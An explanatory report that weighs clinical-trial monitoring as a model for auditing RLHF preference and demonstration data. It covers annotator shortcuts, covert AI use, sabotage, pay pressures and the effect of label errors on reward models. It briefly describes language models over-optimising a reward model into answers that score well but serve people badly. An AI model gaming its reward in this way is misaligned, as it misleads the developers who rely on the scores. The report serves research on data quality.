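# Auditing human preference and demonstration data with methods from clinical trial monitoring

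## What are preference and demonstration data, and why compare them with clinical trial data?

Preference data and demonstration data are records of human work that AI developers use to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A demonstration is an example answer that a person wrote for a model to imitate. A preference record shows which of two or more model answers a person judged best. The people who do this work are called annotators. They are usually contractors, and the developer that pays them seldom sees them work.

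Sponsors of clinical trials, the organisations responsible for testing a treatment and for the quality of the data, have long faced a similar difficulty. Their data come from many hospitals, and nobody from the sponsor is present when a nurse takes a reading. To decide which data to trust, sponsors check entries against original records, spend more effort where the risk is higher, and run statistical tests that can expose invented numbers. The same methods might work for auditing training data, but to judge whether they would, we need to know something about how each kind of data is produced.

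### How human judgments train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, and at that stage it tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of an untuned Llama 3.1 model that received the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It added George W. Bush's name, then continued with state governors, plant-breeding treaties and calendar trivia. A model with further training gave only the name and the dates of office. An important part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards answers that people would probably prefer.

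The standard early example is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which meant reading a prompt, working out what its author probably wanted, and writing a suitable answer. Some prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors wrote the earliest ones themselves because few customers were yet sending the model plain instructions. The set covered about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to reproduce the answers, again by predicting the next word. The model learns the wording of whatever the annotator submits, including text pasted from elsewhere.

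Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking produced many preference records, from six pairs for four answers to 36 for nine. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with about half the time by chance. Other developers show two answers and ask how strongly the annotator prefers one of them. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale for this, but Lambert notes that the training used only which answer was preferred.

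OpenAI then fitted a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Under this formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A depends only on how far its score is above B's. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The standard calculation has no term for care or effort, so a click from someone who read neither answer counts as much as a considered judgment. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences and "not a law of nature".

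In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step, with no human labels. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, a language model trained too hard to raise its scores can produce answers that score well but serve people badly. A penalty limits this by keeping the model close to the version that learned from demonstrations. Developers can repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers.

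RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert reports that large sets of model-written demonstrations work best on most tasks, and that developers also train models on problems where a program can check the answer. Annotators still compare answers, but much of their other work is now writing prompts and doing tasks near the limit of what models can do. There is no public information on how much of the newest models' preference data comes from human judges and how much from AI judges. An audit of human data would therefore cover a smaller share of the training material than it would have in 2022, but that share includes many judgments no program can check.

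### Developer, vendor, annotator

Developers commonly buy human data from a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators. The two sides agree on a contract and long written instructions full of corner cases, and the vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches. According to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and a typical one might run for six weeks. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert adds that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. He considers collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and notes that, as of 2026, nobody had released an open model together with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

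Each link in this chain moves the developer further from the evaluator's judgment. Pay can make this worse. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that evaluators are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners, for instance by skipping the reading or handing the task to a chatbot.

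Developers most often check data quality by measuring agreement. Several annotators label the same item, and the team takes a match as a sign of quality. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams, and they think teams rely far too heavily on this one measure. Annotators can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. Harvey et al. also acknowledge in a footnote that agreement may mean little for preference judgments or newly written text, since two careful people can prefer different answers and would not write the same demonstration. Some teams also have experts label a portion of the items and treat those labels as correct, but this leaves open whether the experts are right.

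One academic project published its whole checking process. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected separate judgments of how helpful and how harmful a model's answers were. They passed over the large online labour platforms and hired a local annotation firm, because they wanted legal agreements and face-to-face meetings. The firm started with about 200 candidates. To stay, a candidate had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answer key, and 70 people did. Checking then ran through three parties:

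1. An annotator finished a batch of work.
2. The firm's quality team reviewed the batch against standards that the researchers had set.
3. The researchers sampled at least 10% of the batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they had drawn.

Two researchers had to approve any rejection. The team did not aim for full agreement because it thought this was unrealistic and too expensive. Aiming for it might also have introduced the researchers' own biases into the data.

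Many projects document less careful checks than these, but the process dates from 2023 and may not resemble what large developers do now. A trial monitor would still notice gaps. Both reviews looked only at the finished label, not at how the annotator reached it, so an annotator who skimmed the answers and guessed well would pass. A poor batch could also pass by chance. If researchers would accept only 85% of the labels in a batch of 500, a sample of 50 would still meet the 90% threshold about one time in five. The 10% minimum sample was the same for every batch, regardless of the annotator's record or how much harm a wrong label might do.

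### The parts of a clinical trial

In a trial with many sites, the person who observes is also separate from the organisation that pays for the work, called the sponsor, but international rules govern how the sponsor must deal with this separation. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) is the current text and sets out the duties of everyone involved.

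In a trial of a drug for high blood pressure, the sponsor writes a protocol, the detailed plan of the trial, and makes agreements with sites, the hospitals and clinics that enrol patients. At a scheduled visit, a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure and notes it in the hospital chart, which is the source record, or first record of the event. Someone at the site then enters the reading in the case report form, which the site uses to send the sponsor the data required by the protocol. The sponsor's statisticians work from this form and never meet the patient. Under the guideline, the form has to match the source record or the site has to explain any difference, and any correction must leave the original entry visible.

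A monitor checks this on the sponsor's behalf. The guideline bars anyone who takes part in the clinical work at a site from monitoring that site. The monitor compares a sample of the reported data with the source records (source data verification) and looks for missing values, outliers and numbers that vary less than real measurements should. Monitors can do much of this remotely, on data that the sponsor has pooled from all sites. Sites must agree in advance to open their source records to direct inspection. A sponsor that hands tasks to an outside company remains ultimately responsible for the reliability of the data.

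*Risk-proportionate clinical trial monitoring* (Tudur Smith, Williamson and colleagues, 2014) describes such a system at a non-commercial trials unit in Liverpool. Before each trial, staff scored its likely hazards and wrote a monitoring plan to suit them. The plan could include thresholds for action, such as 5% of a site's patients having no result for the trial's main outcome. If a site crossed that threshold, the unit called it, and then visited if the next report showed the same problem. The team presented this as one unit's practice and said there was little evidence at the time on which monitoring methods work best.

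### Where the two chains match

Set side by side, the parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Clinical trial | Training data |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | AI developer |
| Site | Annotator or vendor team |
| Patient visit | Task |
| Source record | No settled equivalent; perhaps drafts or activity logs |
| Case report form | Submitted label or demonstration |
| Monitor | Vendor's quality team, or the developer's own staff |

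Preference and demonstration data resemble clinical trial data in that paid third parties report events the buyer did not see. A trial sponsor is not present when a nurse reads a dial, and a developer cannot see whether an annotator read both answers before choosing one. In both settings, many people follow the same written instructions, so the buyer can compare their results and investigate why one person's look odd.

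Some rows fit badly. A vendor's quality team works for the company whose output it reviews, so it is less independent than a trial monitor should be. The row for source records fits even worse. A hospital keeps charts to treat patients, whether or not a trial is going on, while an annotation task leaves only the records that the software saves. A developer can inspect those records only if it runs the software or has secured access from the vendor.

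### A reading and a preference

The largest difference from clinical trial data is that a preference may not exist until someone asks for it. A patient has a blood pressure whether or not anyone records it, so the chart is either right or wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions to argue that annotators often make up a preference on the spot, or answer without having one. In a 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions months apart gave answers that were close to random. Wording also affects choices, and people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% death rate.

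When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from data on harmful content, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They think annotators' choices probably rest on stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. They have the most doubt about this for questions of value, such as whether a reply is politically neutral.

Trials also have data of this sort. The guideline counts a patient's own electronic entries, such as a pain score, as source records. A monitor can confirm that the patient made the entry and that the sponsor received it unchanged, but can't check the pain itself against a chart. Much of a preference label can't be checked against a separate record either. But some facts about the work do exist apart from the annotator's report, such as whether the annotator opened both answers, how long they stayed on the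 screen, and whether they typed or pasted the demonstration. If methods from trials carry over at all, they will most likely apply to these facts first.

Applying clinical trial monitoring to preference or demonstration data is still a proposal. As of early December 2026 there appears to be no published attempt to do it, so nobody has shown that it would catch bad work or be worth its cost. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) comes closest. It recommends setting numerical limits in advance that trigger a review, a pause in enrolment or a halt, and logging every decision about data quality with the time it was made. Both practices are familiar in trial monitoring. But the guidelines are for experiments that measure how AI tools affect their users, and the data they protect are research results rather than training data.

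## How often do annotators take shortcuts or hand the work to AI?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measured rate of shortcuts for the datasets that frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, train on. A shortcut means submitting work without the judgment the developer paid for, such as by clicking at random or skipping the reading. One kind is undisclosed AI use, where an annotator breaks the rules by submitting a model's text or choice as their own. Contractors' accounts and leaked documents show that annotators take shortcuts in commercial training work, including undisclosed AI use. Studies of research platforms report some rates, but for other tasks and mostly for earlier years.

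### Reports from AI training work

The most recent direct evidence comes from contractors who work on OpenAI's models. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, described how they read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several ChatGPT answers. Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that employers had fired several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI. One contractor told Cox that people lose the job for this "all the time", and that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

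Two of the contractors worked for the vendor Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson replied that the company's contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. The statement contains no figures. In a workforce of thousands, "tons" could mean 1% of people or 20%.

Dismissals would be a poor measure of how many annotators use AI, even if a vendor published them. At OpenAI's contractors, human reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI text and very fast work. Their instructions forbid AI detection tools on the grounds that they are unreliable. The number of people caught therefore depends on how well reviewers can spot AI text, and they may miss annotators who rewrite a chatbot's answers in their own style.

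A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes chose the worst one on purpose to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. This one anonymous account shows that deliberate sabotage happens, but not how often.

An earlier case concerns Scale AI, a large vendor, and its work for Google. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarised a 2025 investigation by the business magazine Inc, which had obtained internal documents. The programme, Bulba Experts, was supposed to employ specialists, but between March 2023 and April 2024 it received large amounts of what the documents call spam, including "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". A former manager on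 Remotasks, one of Scale's platforms, told Inc that colleagues had once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, and that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for. Many of the spammers still got paid, and some whom the company caught came back by hiding their location with a VPN.

Scale AI rejected the story as full of inaccuracies. A spokesperson said the documents showed that the company had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. The two accounts do not fully contradict each other, because the former workers described the work submitted to Scale AI, while the company was defending the data it delivered. Neither side said how much bad work remained in the delivered data, which is the figure a developer needs. The count of 800 spammers is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people worked on the programme.

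*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the team behind Community Alignment, a published preference dataset, removed more than 350 annotators who had failed multiple checks. In the main phase of collection, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in their own words. The team audited these explanations and removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, pasted them in, or appeared to have written them with AI. The total also includes people who failed attention tests and leaves out anyone the checks missed, so it doesn't show how many annotators used AI.

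### What researchers see on crowdsourcing platforms

Academics have collected more systematic evidence from platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they hire people for surveys and small writing or labelling tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had used crowdsourcing to collect free-text answers, 44 had seen signs that workers used AI, and 38 said training a machine learning model was one of their goals.

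The 44% is the share of researchers who had seen AI use, and the share of workers who used AI could be much lower or higher. A researcher who noticed one chatbot answer among a thousand counts the same as one who found hundreds. People who worry about the problem were more likely to answer the survey, as Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge, which would raise the figure, while missed cases would lower it. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had seen AI use, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for.

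Most of the signals that these 44 researchers relied on call for personal judgment:

| Signal | Researchers, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Writing style typical of AI | 28 |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 19 |
| Very similar answers from several workers | 14 |
| Formatting marks of the kind chatbots produce | 14 |
| Close resemblance to known AI output | 13 |
| The worker's own disclosure | 9 |
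| An automated detection tool | 5 |

Researchers also differed in what they did next. Of the 44, 25 excluded the suspect answers, 12 kept them with a label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis, and six kept them without any special treatment. Seventeen rejected the workers' submissions, 17 blocked the workers, and 13 took no action against anyone. These counts overlap because some researchers took more than one step. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which the instructions did not forbid.

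Estimates of the share of workers who use AI are older. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*). They trained a classifier on summaries written by people before ChatGPT and summaries written by ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 new submissions. It marked 21 (46%) as AI-written at the ordinary threshold and 15 (33%) at a stricter one. Because the sample is small, the stricter estimate has a 95% interval from 20% to 45%.

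The following month Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the task to 168 workers on Prolific and again estimated that about a third had used AI. They then split another 720 workers into groups. The estimate was 27.6% among workers who faced no restrictions, and 15.9% among those who were asked directly not to use AI and saw the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable. The team had strong clues that 31 people had used AI, such as an impossibly fast finish or pasted traces of the ChatGPT website, but only 11 of them admitted it.

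The figure of "about a third" dates from 2023 and comes from a task that the researchers chose partly because chatbots did it easily. The researchers had not told workers in either of the two studies to avoid AI, so many of those who used it broke no rule. Annotators on commercial projects in 2026 have far better models, but they may also be explicitly banned from using them and lose their jobs if they do. Nobody has shown which change matters more, so an auditor who applied the 2023 figure to a new preference dataset would be guessing.

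To measure the rate properly, a developer or vendor would have to decide in advance which conduct to count, then draw a random sample of delivered items and find out how the annotator produced each one.

### Kinds of misconduct

Vendors use broad words such as "spam" and "cheating" for several kinds of conduct that leave different traces in the data. An auditor needs at least seven categories, because a different part of the record may still be reliable in each.

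| Conduct | What happens | What may still be sound |
|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | The annotator picks an answer without reading | Nothing in the label |
| Position or length rule | The annotator always picks, say, the left or the longer answer | Labels where the rule happens to match a considered choice |
| Copied text | The annotator pastes from the prompt, a website or their own earlier work | The content, if it is correct and fits the task |
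| AI-written text | A chatbot writes the demonstration or the explanation | A rating that the annotator made personally |
| AI-chosen label | A chatbot picks the preferred answer | The label, where people would have agreed with the chatbot |
| Account sharing | Someone other than the registered person does the work | The work itself, but not the identity attached to it |
| Sabotage | The annotator deliberately picks a bad answer | The reading, since the annotator has to know which answer is bad |

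Agreement rates between annotators can reveal some kinds of bad work but not others. If careful annotators agree with each other 72.6% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors did, someone who clicks at random would match a careful colleague only about 50% of the time. So would someone who always picks the left answer, if the software shuffles the order. Someone who always picks the longer answer would match careful annotators 60% of the time if they prefer the longer answer in, say, 60% of pairs, and that could pass for unusual taste. A saboteur who reverses every considered choice would match only 27.4% of the time and stand out. But one who does this on half the items and works honestly on the rest would match 50% of the time, about the same as the random clicker.

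Copied text is easy to mistake for AI text. In the June 2023 study, workers pasted something while writing 41 of the 46 summaries, but the stricter classifier marked only 15 of those as AI-written. Many workers had pasted phrases or whole passages from the abstract they were supposed to summarise. Copying from the abstract may still be a shortcut, but it is different from using AI, and auditors can't distinguish the two from a log of paste events unless they also have the pasted content.

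AI-written text and AI-chosen labels often come from the same task, but they affect different data. A contractor on Project Lily could read every answer, rate them honestly, and then have a chatbot write the critique. The ratings would still be genuine preference data. Another contractor could ask a chatbot which answer is best and write the critique by hand. A reviewer who looks for AI-sounding prose would catch the first contractor but miss the second, who did more damage to the preference data. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a quality measure for annotation tasks that is meant to expose this kind of cheating. It leaves to later work how to distinguish harmful cheating from productive cooperation with AI.

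An annotator who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a preference may adopt its judgment without intending to, so the line between consulting a model and handing it the work is hard to draw. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective questions. Some annotators saw labels suggested by a model and followed them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. They were no faster than the others, but they felt more confident. The researchers supplied the suggestions, so the experiment measured influence rather than misconduct.

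AI text isn't always worse by the standards of the task. In the Prolific studies, summaries that the classifier marked as AI-written kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, against 31% for the others, though they were much more similar to one another. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating AI use with cheating, since some projects may benefit from it. For an auditor, AI use is misconduct if it breaks the project's rules, whether or not it harms the model.

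When accounts are shared, someone other than the account holder may do the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people on Facebook and WhatsApp trading accounts on Outlier, another Scale AI platform. Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so an account from a rich country is valuable to someone in a poor one. One worker said that the owner of a Canadian account gave him half the earnings. Another said that he managed a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Some of the trade is a scam. When AlgorithmWatch's reporters tried to buy an account, the seller took $100 and then asked for more. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it promptly investigates suspicious accounts.

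Some taskers may work carefully, since one told AlgorithmWatch that poor quality was the reason accounts got suspended. But account sharing undermines any audit that compares annotators. An auditor would mistake several people behind one account for a single erratic annotator, or one person behind several accounts for independent annotators who agree.

### Pay, time limits and unclear rules

Workers' accounts suggest that the way they are paid makes shortcuts tempting. Crowdwork platforms pay remote workers by the task, and only if the client approves the result, according to SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational corporations. Workers can therefore earn more per hour by working faster. If a task pays $2.50 and takes ten minutes with careful reading, an annotator earns $15 an hour. One who skims and finishes in four minutes earns $37.50 an hour if nobody notices.

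*Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes workers in Brazil who often used ChatGPT to help classify posts and advertisements they were checking for Meta through the vendor Appen. They turned to it because they were paid only about $0.10 per post, lacked adequate guidelines, and had to check 40 posts an hour. That left about 90 seconds for each, including posts about politics and devastating floods. Appen and Meta declined to answer Dias's questions. These workers were checking facts rather than comparing model answers, but an annotator with 90 seconds to read two long answers would face the same temptation.

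Workers can also lose pay for work they have already done if they exceed a time limit. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on in-depth interviews with more than 50 data workers. On Outlier, an on-screen timer tracks the work, and a worker who needs longer can give up the task or continue at a reduced rate. On some projects, a worker who also exceeds the extra time gets nothing. A teacher with a PhD described spending two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but could not find the other, and watched the timer approach the point at which the work would go unpaid.

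One former Outlier worker described a task in which workers had two hours to make an AI model fail and received no pay if it didn't. Workers who found no real weakness therefore had a reason to exaggerate a minor error, since they might then be paid. The account comes from a 2025 survey of 160 data workers, 15 of whom were also interviewed, by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group.

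Of the 69% of respondents who had to meet average task times, more than half felt the times were often too short to do the work accurately. A worker for the vendor Telus gave the example of having five minutes to review a three-hour video. The standards for staying in good standing were completely clear to 14% of respondents, somewhat unclear to 50% and very unclear to 36%. An AI fact-checker guessed that bad instructions caused three-quarters of all poor or unusable work. If that is roughly right, an auditor who treats every bad label as a shortcut will blame many workers who were trying to follow the instructions.

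The rules on AI use also differ between projects. AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's models for the vendor GlobalLogic and was told to consult Google's model when he did not know something: "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes and move on". He could have lost his job for doing the same on an OpenAI project. Workers may also never learn which rule they broke. One Outlier worker was suspended for three months before a manager restored the account without explaining what had gone wrong.

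The survey is limited evidence about shortcuts because it documents pressure but does not measure how often pressure leads to cheating. Respondents also came through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, and both organisations campaign for better conditions. Skipping a task or passing it on is more honest than guessing, and more than sixty per cent of respondents said they did so at least occasionally because the time was too short.

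Pay probably isn't the whole explanation. Specialists who train models can earn $150 an hour or more, although Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even their work as precarious. The contractor who admitted using AI on an OpenAI project told Cox they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Better pay and longer time limits might help someone who is rushed or bored, but would probably do little to stop a contractor who picks the worst answer on purpose.

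## Which data errors damage a model, and which wash out?

Errors in preference data do the most damage when they favour one kind of answer, such as the longer one. Random errors weaken the data but leave the majority preference in place, so a developer can make up for them by collecting more labels. The number of extra labels needed grows quickly as random errors become more common.

### Random errors

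Suppose that careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that a share e of the labels (the flip rate) are the reverse of the considered judgment. A's recorded share of wins, q, then consists of its true wins that stayed intact and B's wins that a flip turned round:

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives:

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

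At a flip rate of 0.2, the factor (1 − 2e) is 0.6. If 70% of careful annotators prefer A, the data will show about 62%. A still wins, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 12.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so a lead 0.6 times as large needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many. Each label therefore carries about (1 − 2e)², or 36%, of the information it would carry without flips, where e is the fraction of labels flipped (here 20%). This approximation is most accurate for close pairs. Where 90% of annotators prefer A, a label carries only about 17%, though a developer needs few labels to show that most annotators prefer A.

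Someone who clicks at random reverses the considered judgment half the time, so if a share r of labels come from random clicks, the flip rate is r/2.

| Labels from random clicks | Flip rate | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 81% | 1.2 times as many |
| 20% | 10% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 40% | 20% | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 60% | 30% | 16% | 6.3 times |
| 80% | 40% | 4% | 25 times |

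When 40% of labels are random clicks and the developer can't tell which ones, the dataset keeps only 36% of the information it would have if every label were sound. If an auditor found and removed every random click, the developer would need only about 1.7 times the original number of labels to match a clean dataset of the original size. A saboteur who reverses every choice does twice as much harm as a random clicker, who reverses about half of them.

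*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a matching result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. For a flip rate e, the bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so keeping the same bound again takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many records. The proof assumes a simplified model and a training formula corrected for a known flip rate. Without the correction, flips distort the strength of preferences even when they preserve the order. For example, a two-point lead corresponds to an 88% chance of winning. A flip rate of 0.2 lowers the recorded figure to 73%, and a reward model fitted to that figure would learn a lead of only about one point.

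### Errors that favour one kind of answer

Now suppose that 40% of careful annotators prefer the longer of two answers, and that 20% of labels come from people who always pick the longer one. The recorded share for the longer answer is:

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 100% = 52%

Most of the recorded labels now favor the longer answer. If the same 20% of labels had come from random clicks, the longer answer's recorded share would have been 42%, and the shorter answer would still have won.

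Collecting more labels does not correct this error. Suppose 52% of labels favor the longer answer, although people actually prefer the shorter one more often. With 100 labels, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 62%, so a cautious developer would not draw a conclusion. With 10,000 labels, it runs from 51% to 53%, and the developer would wrongly conclude with confidence that people prefer longer answers. If the true share favoring the longer answer is 40%, the measured share reaches 50% when about 17% of labels come from people who always pick the longer answer. If the true share is 45%, 9% is enough.

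An error has this effect only if it correlates with something in the text. An annotator who always picks the left answer does not cause it if the software shuffles the order, because those choices are then effectively random.

Honest annotators can make these errors too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stress or distressing material may change what annotators reward. If these changes are independent and centred on the annotators' normal judgment, they average out. A lasting shift in one direction would remain after averaging and enter the reward model, even if annotators never influenced each other. Nobody has yet measured this in preference data, so it is still a hypothesis, but the arithmetic is the same as in the length example.

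### The same comparison in clinical trials

*Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Buyse and colleagues, who compared the two kinds of error by adding simulated errors to the results of two published trials. One trial, of 1,186 patients with age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, had found that the drug pegaptanib helped. The other, of 736 patients with advanced bowel cancer, had found no significant benefit from adding the drug cetuximab to their treatment.

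Buyse and colleagues added errors without regard to which treatment a patient had received. Even when these errors affected up to half of the patients, the estimated effect became only slightly less certain, and neither trial's conclusion changed. Errors that favoured one treatment group biased the estimate even when they affected a very small share of patients. The team concluded that sponsors should spend their money mainly on preventing systematic errors.

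Random errors are less certain to wash out in preference data than in a trial. A trial usually has one main question, and data from all its patients help to answer it. A reward model has to learn about many topics, and labels on poetry do little to correct bad labels on tax law. If 5% of all labels are flipped, and the flips fall at random within a topic that makes up 10% of the data, half of that topic's labels are wrong and they carry no information about which response is better.

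### Tests on reward models

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested the effect of random flips by reversing labels in four public preference datasets and training reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. The paper proposes comparing datasets by how much a reward model gains from more data, how well it withstands flipped labels, and how different the two answers in each pair are. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards one half, as the formula implies.

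These percentages make the models look more robust than they are. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would still score 71% of that, so a figure of 78.9% could mean the model had lost most of what it learned. On the other two measures, Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 examples from one dataset could beat 140,000 from another, and that choosing pairs with dissimilar answers helped mainly the smallest model.

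Later work also finds that models tolerate moderate random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored close to one trained on clean data, while one trained on fully random labels scored at about chance. Scores fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety questions. A systematic shift in the ratings did little harm, which seems to contradict the length example. This is probably because the shift was not tied to any feature of the answers, so the reward model had nothing to learn from it.

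Noise also harms the finished language model, and the harm grows faster as noise rises. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained small models on summaries and dialogue, then measured how often each model's answers beat those it gave before preference training. At flip rates below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Three types of noise did similar harm at the same rate, but none was biased toward a particular kind of answer, so the study doesn't show how much harm directional errors do.

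Developers could easily miss damage at lower error rates. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Swapping 10% lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between scores for the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when 16.3% of labels were swapped for a small model and 32.6% for a larger one. The correlation between answer length and score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, so even random errors may give a model a systematic bias.

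Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. When half the labels had been swapped, the model trained on the original labels scored the chosen answers no higher than random picks. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

Which pairs the errors fall on also seems to matter. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model ranked 40% of pairs the other way round. When Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps, the model did so for only 23%. An unsure annotator would do less harm, since guessing on close pairs reverses about half the labels, while Wu reversed all of them. Two of the noise types Gao and colleagues tested concentrated flips on close pairs in this milder way, and were no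 worse than uniform noise. Wu's test is therefore a better guide to a bias that many annotators share on close pairs than to guessing.

Nobody knows the flip rate in real datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. If they were all random flips, each label would carry about 5% of the information in a clean label. But statistical methods for flagging labels can't easily distinguish a mistake from a minority opinion, so the true rate of careless labels could be much lower.

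### Can developers clean the data afterwards?

If software could find bad labels in finished data, developers would have less need to investigate how annotators work. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested this with PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 automatic cleaning methods on four preference datasets. They used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset. A separate reward model scored the trained model's answers, and GPT-4o compared 200 of them with answers from a model trained on the uncleaned data.

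The best method had six public reward models vote on each pair and removed the pair if more than half disagreed with the label. It gave the highest average score on all four datasets. The gain was largest on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, where the score rose from 6.318 to 8.478, and smallest on UltraFeedback, where it rose from 4.109 to 4.253.

Cleaning can also make a model worse. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping the labels that the majority voted against, instead of removing the pairs, lowered the score to 3.179. Yeh and Li found that many of 50 suspect pairs from another dataset had vague or empty prompts, which flipping a label can't fix. The method with the worst head-to-head result removed pairs based on how hard the instruction was to follow. Its model won or tied 38.5% of comparisons on Anthropic's data.

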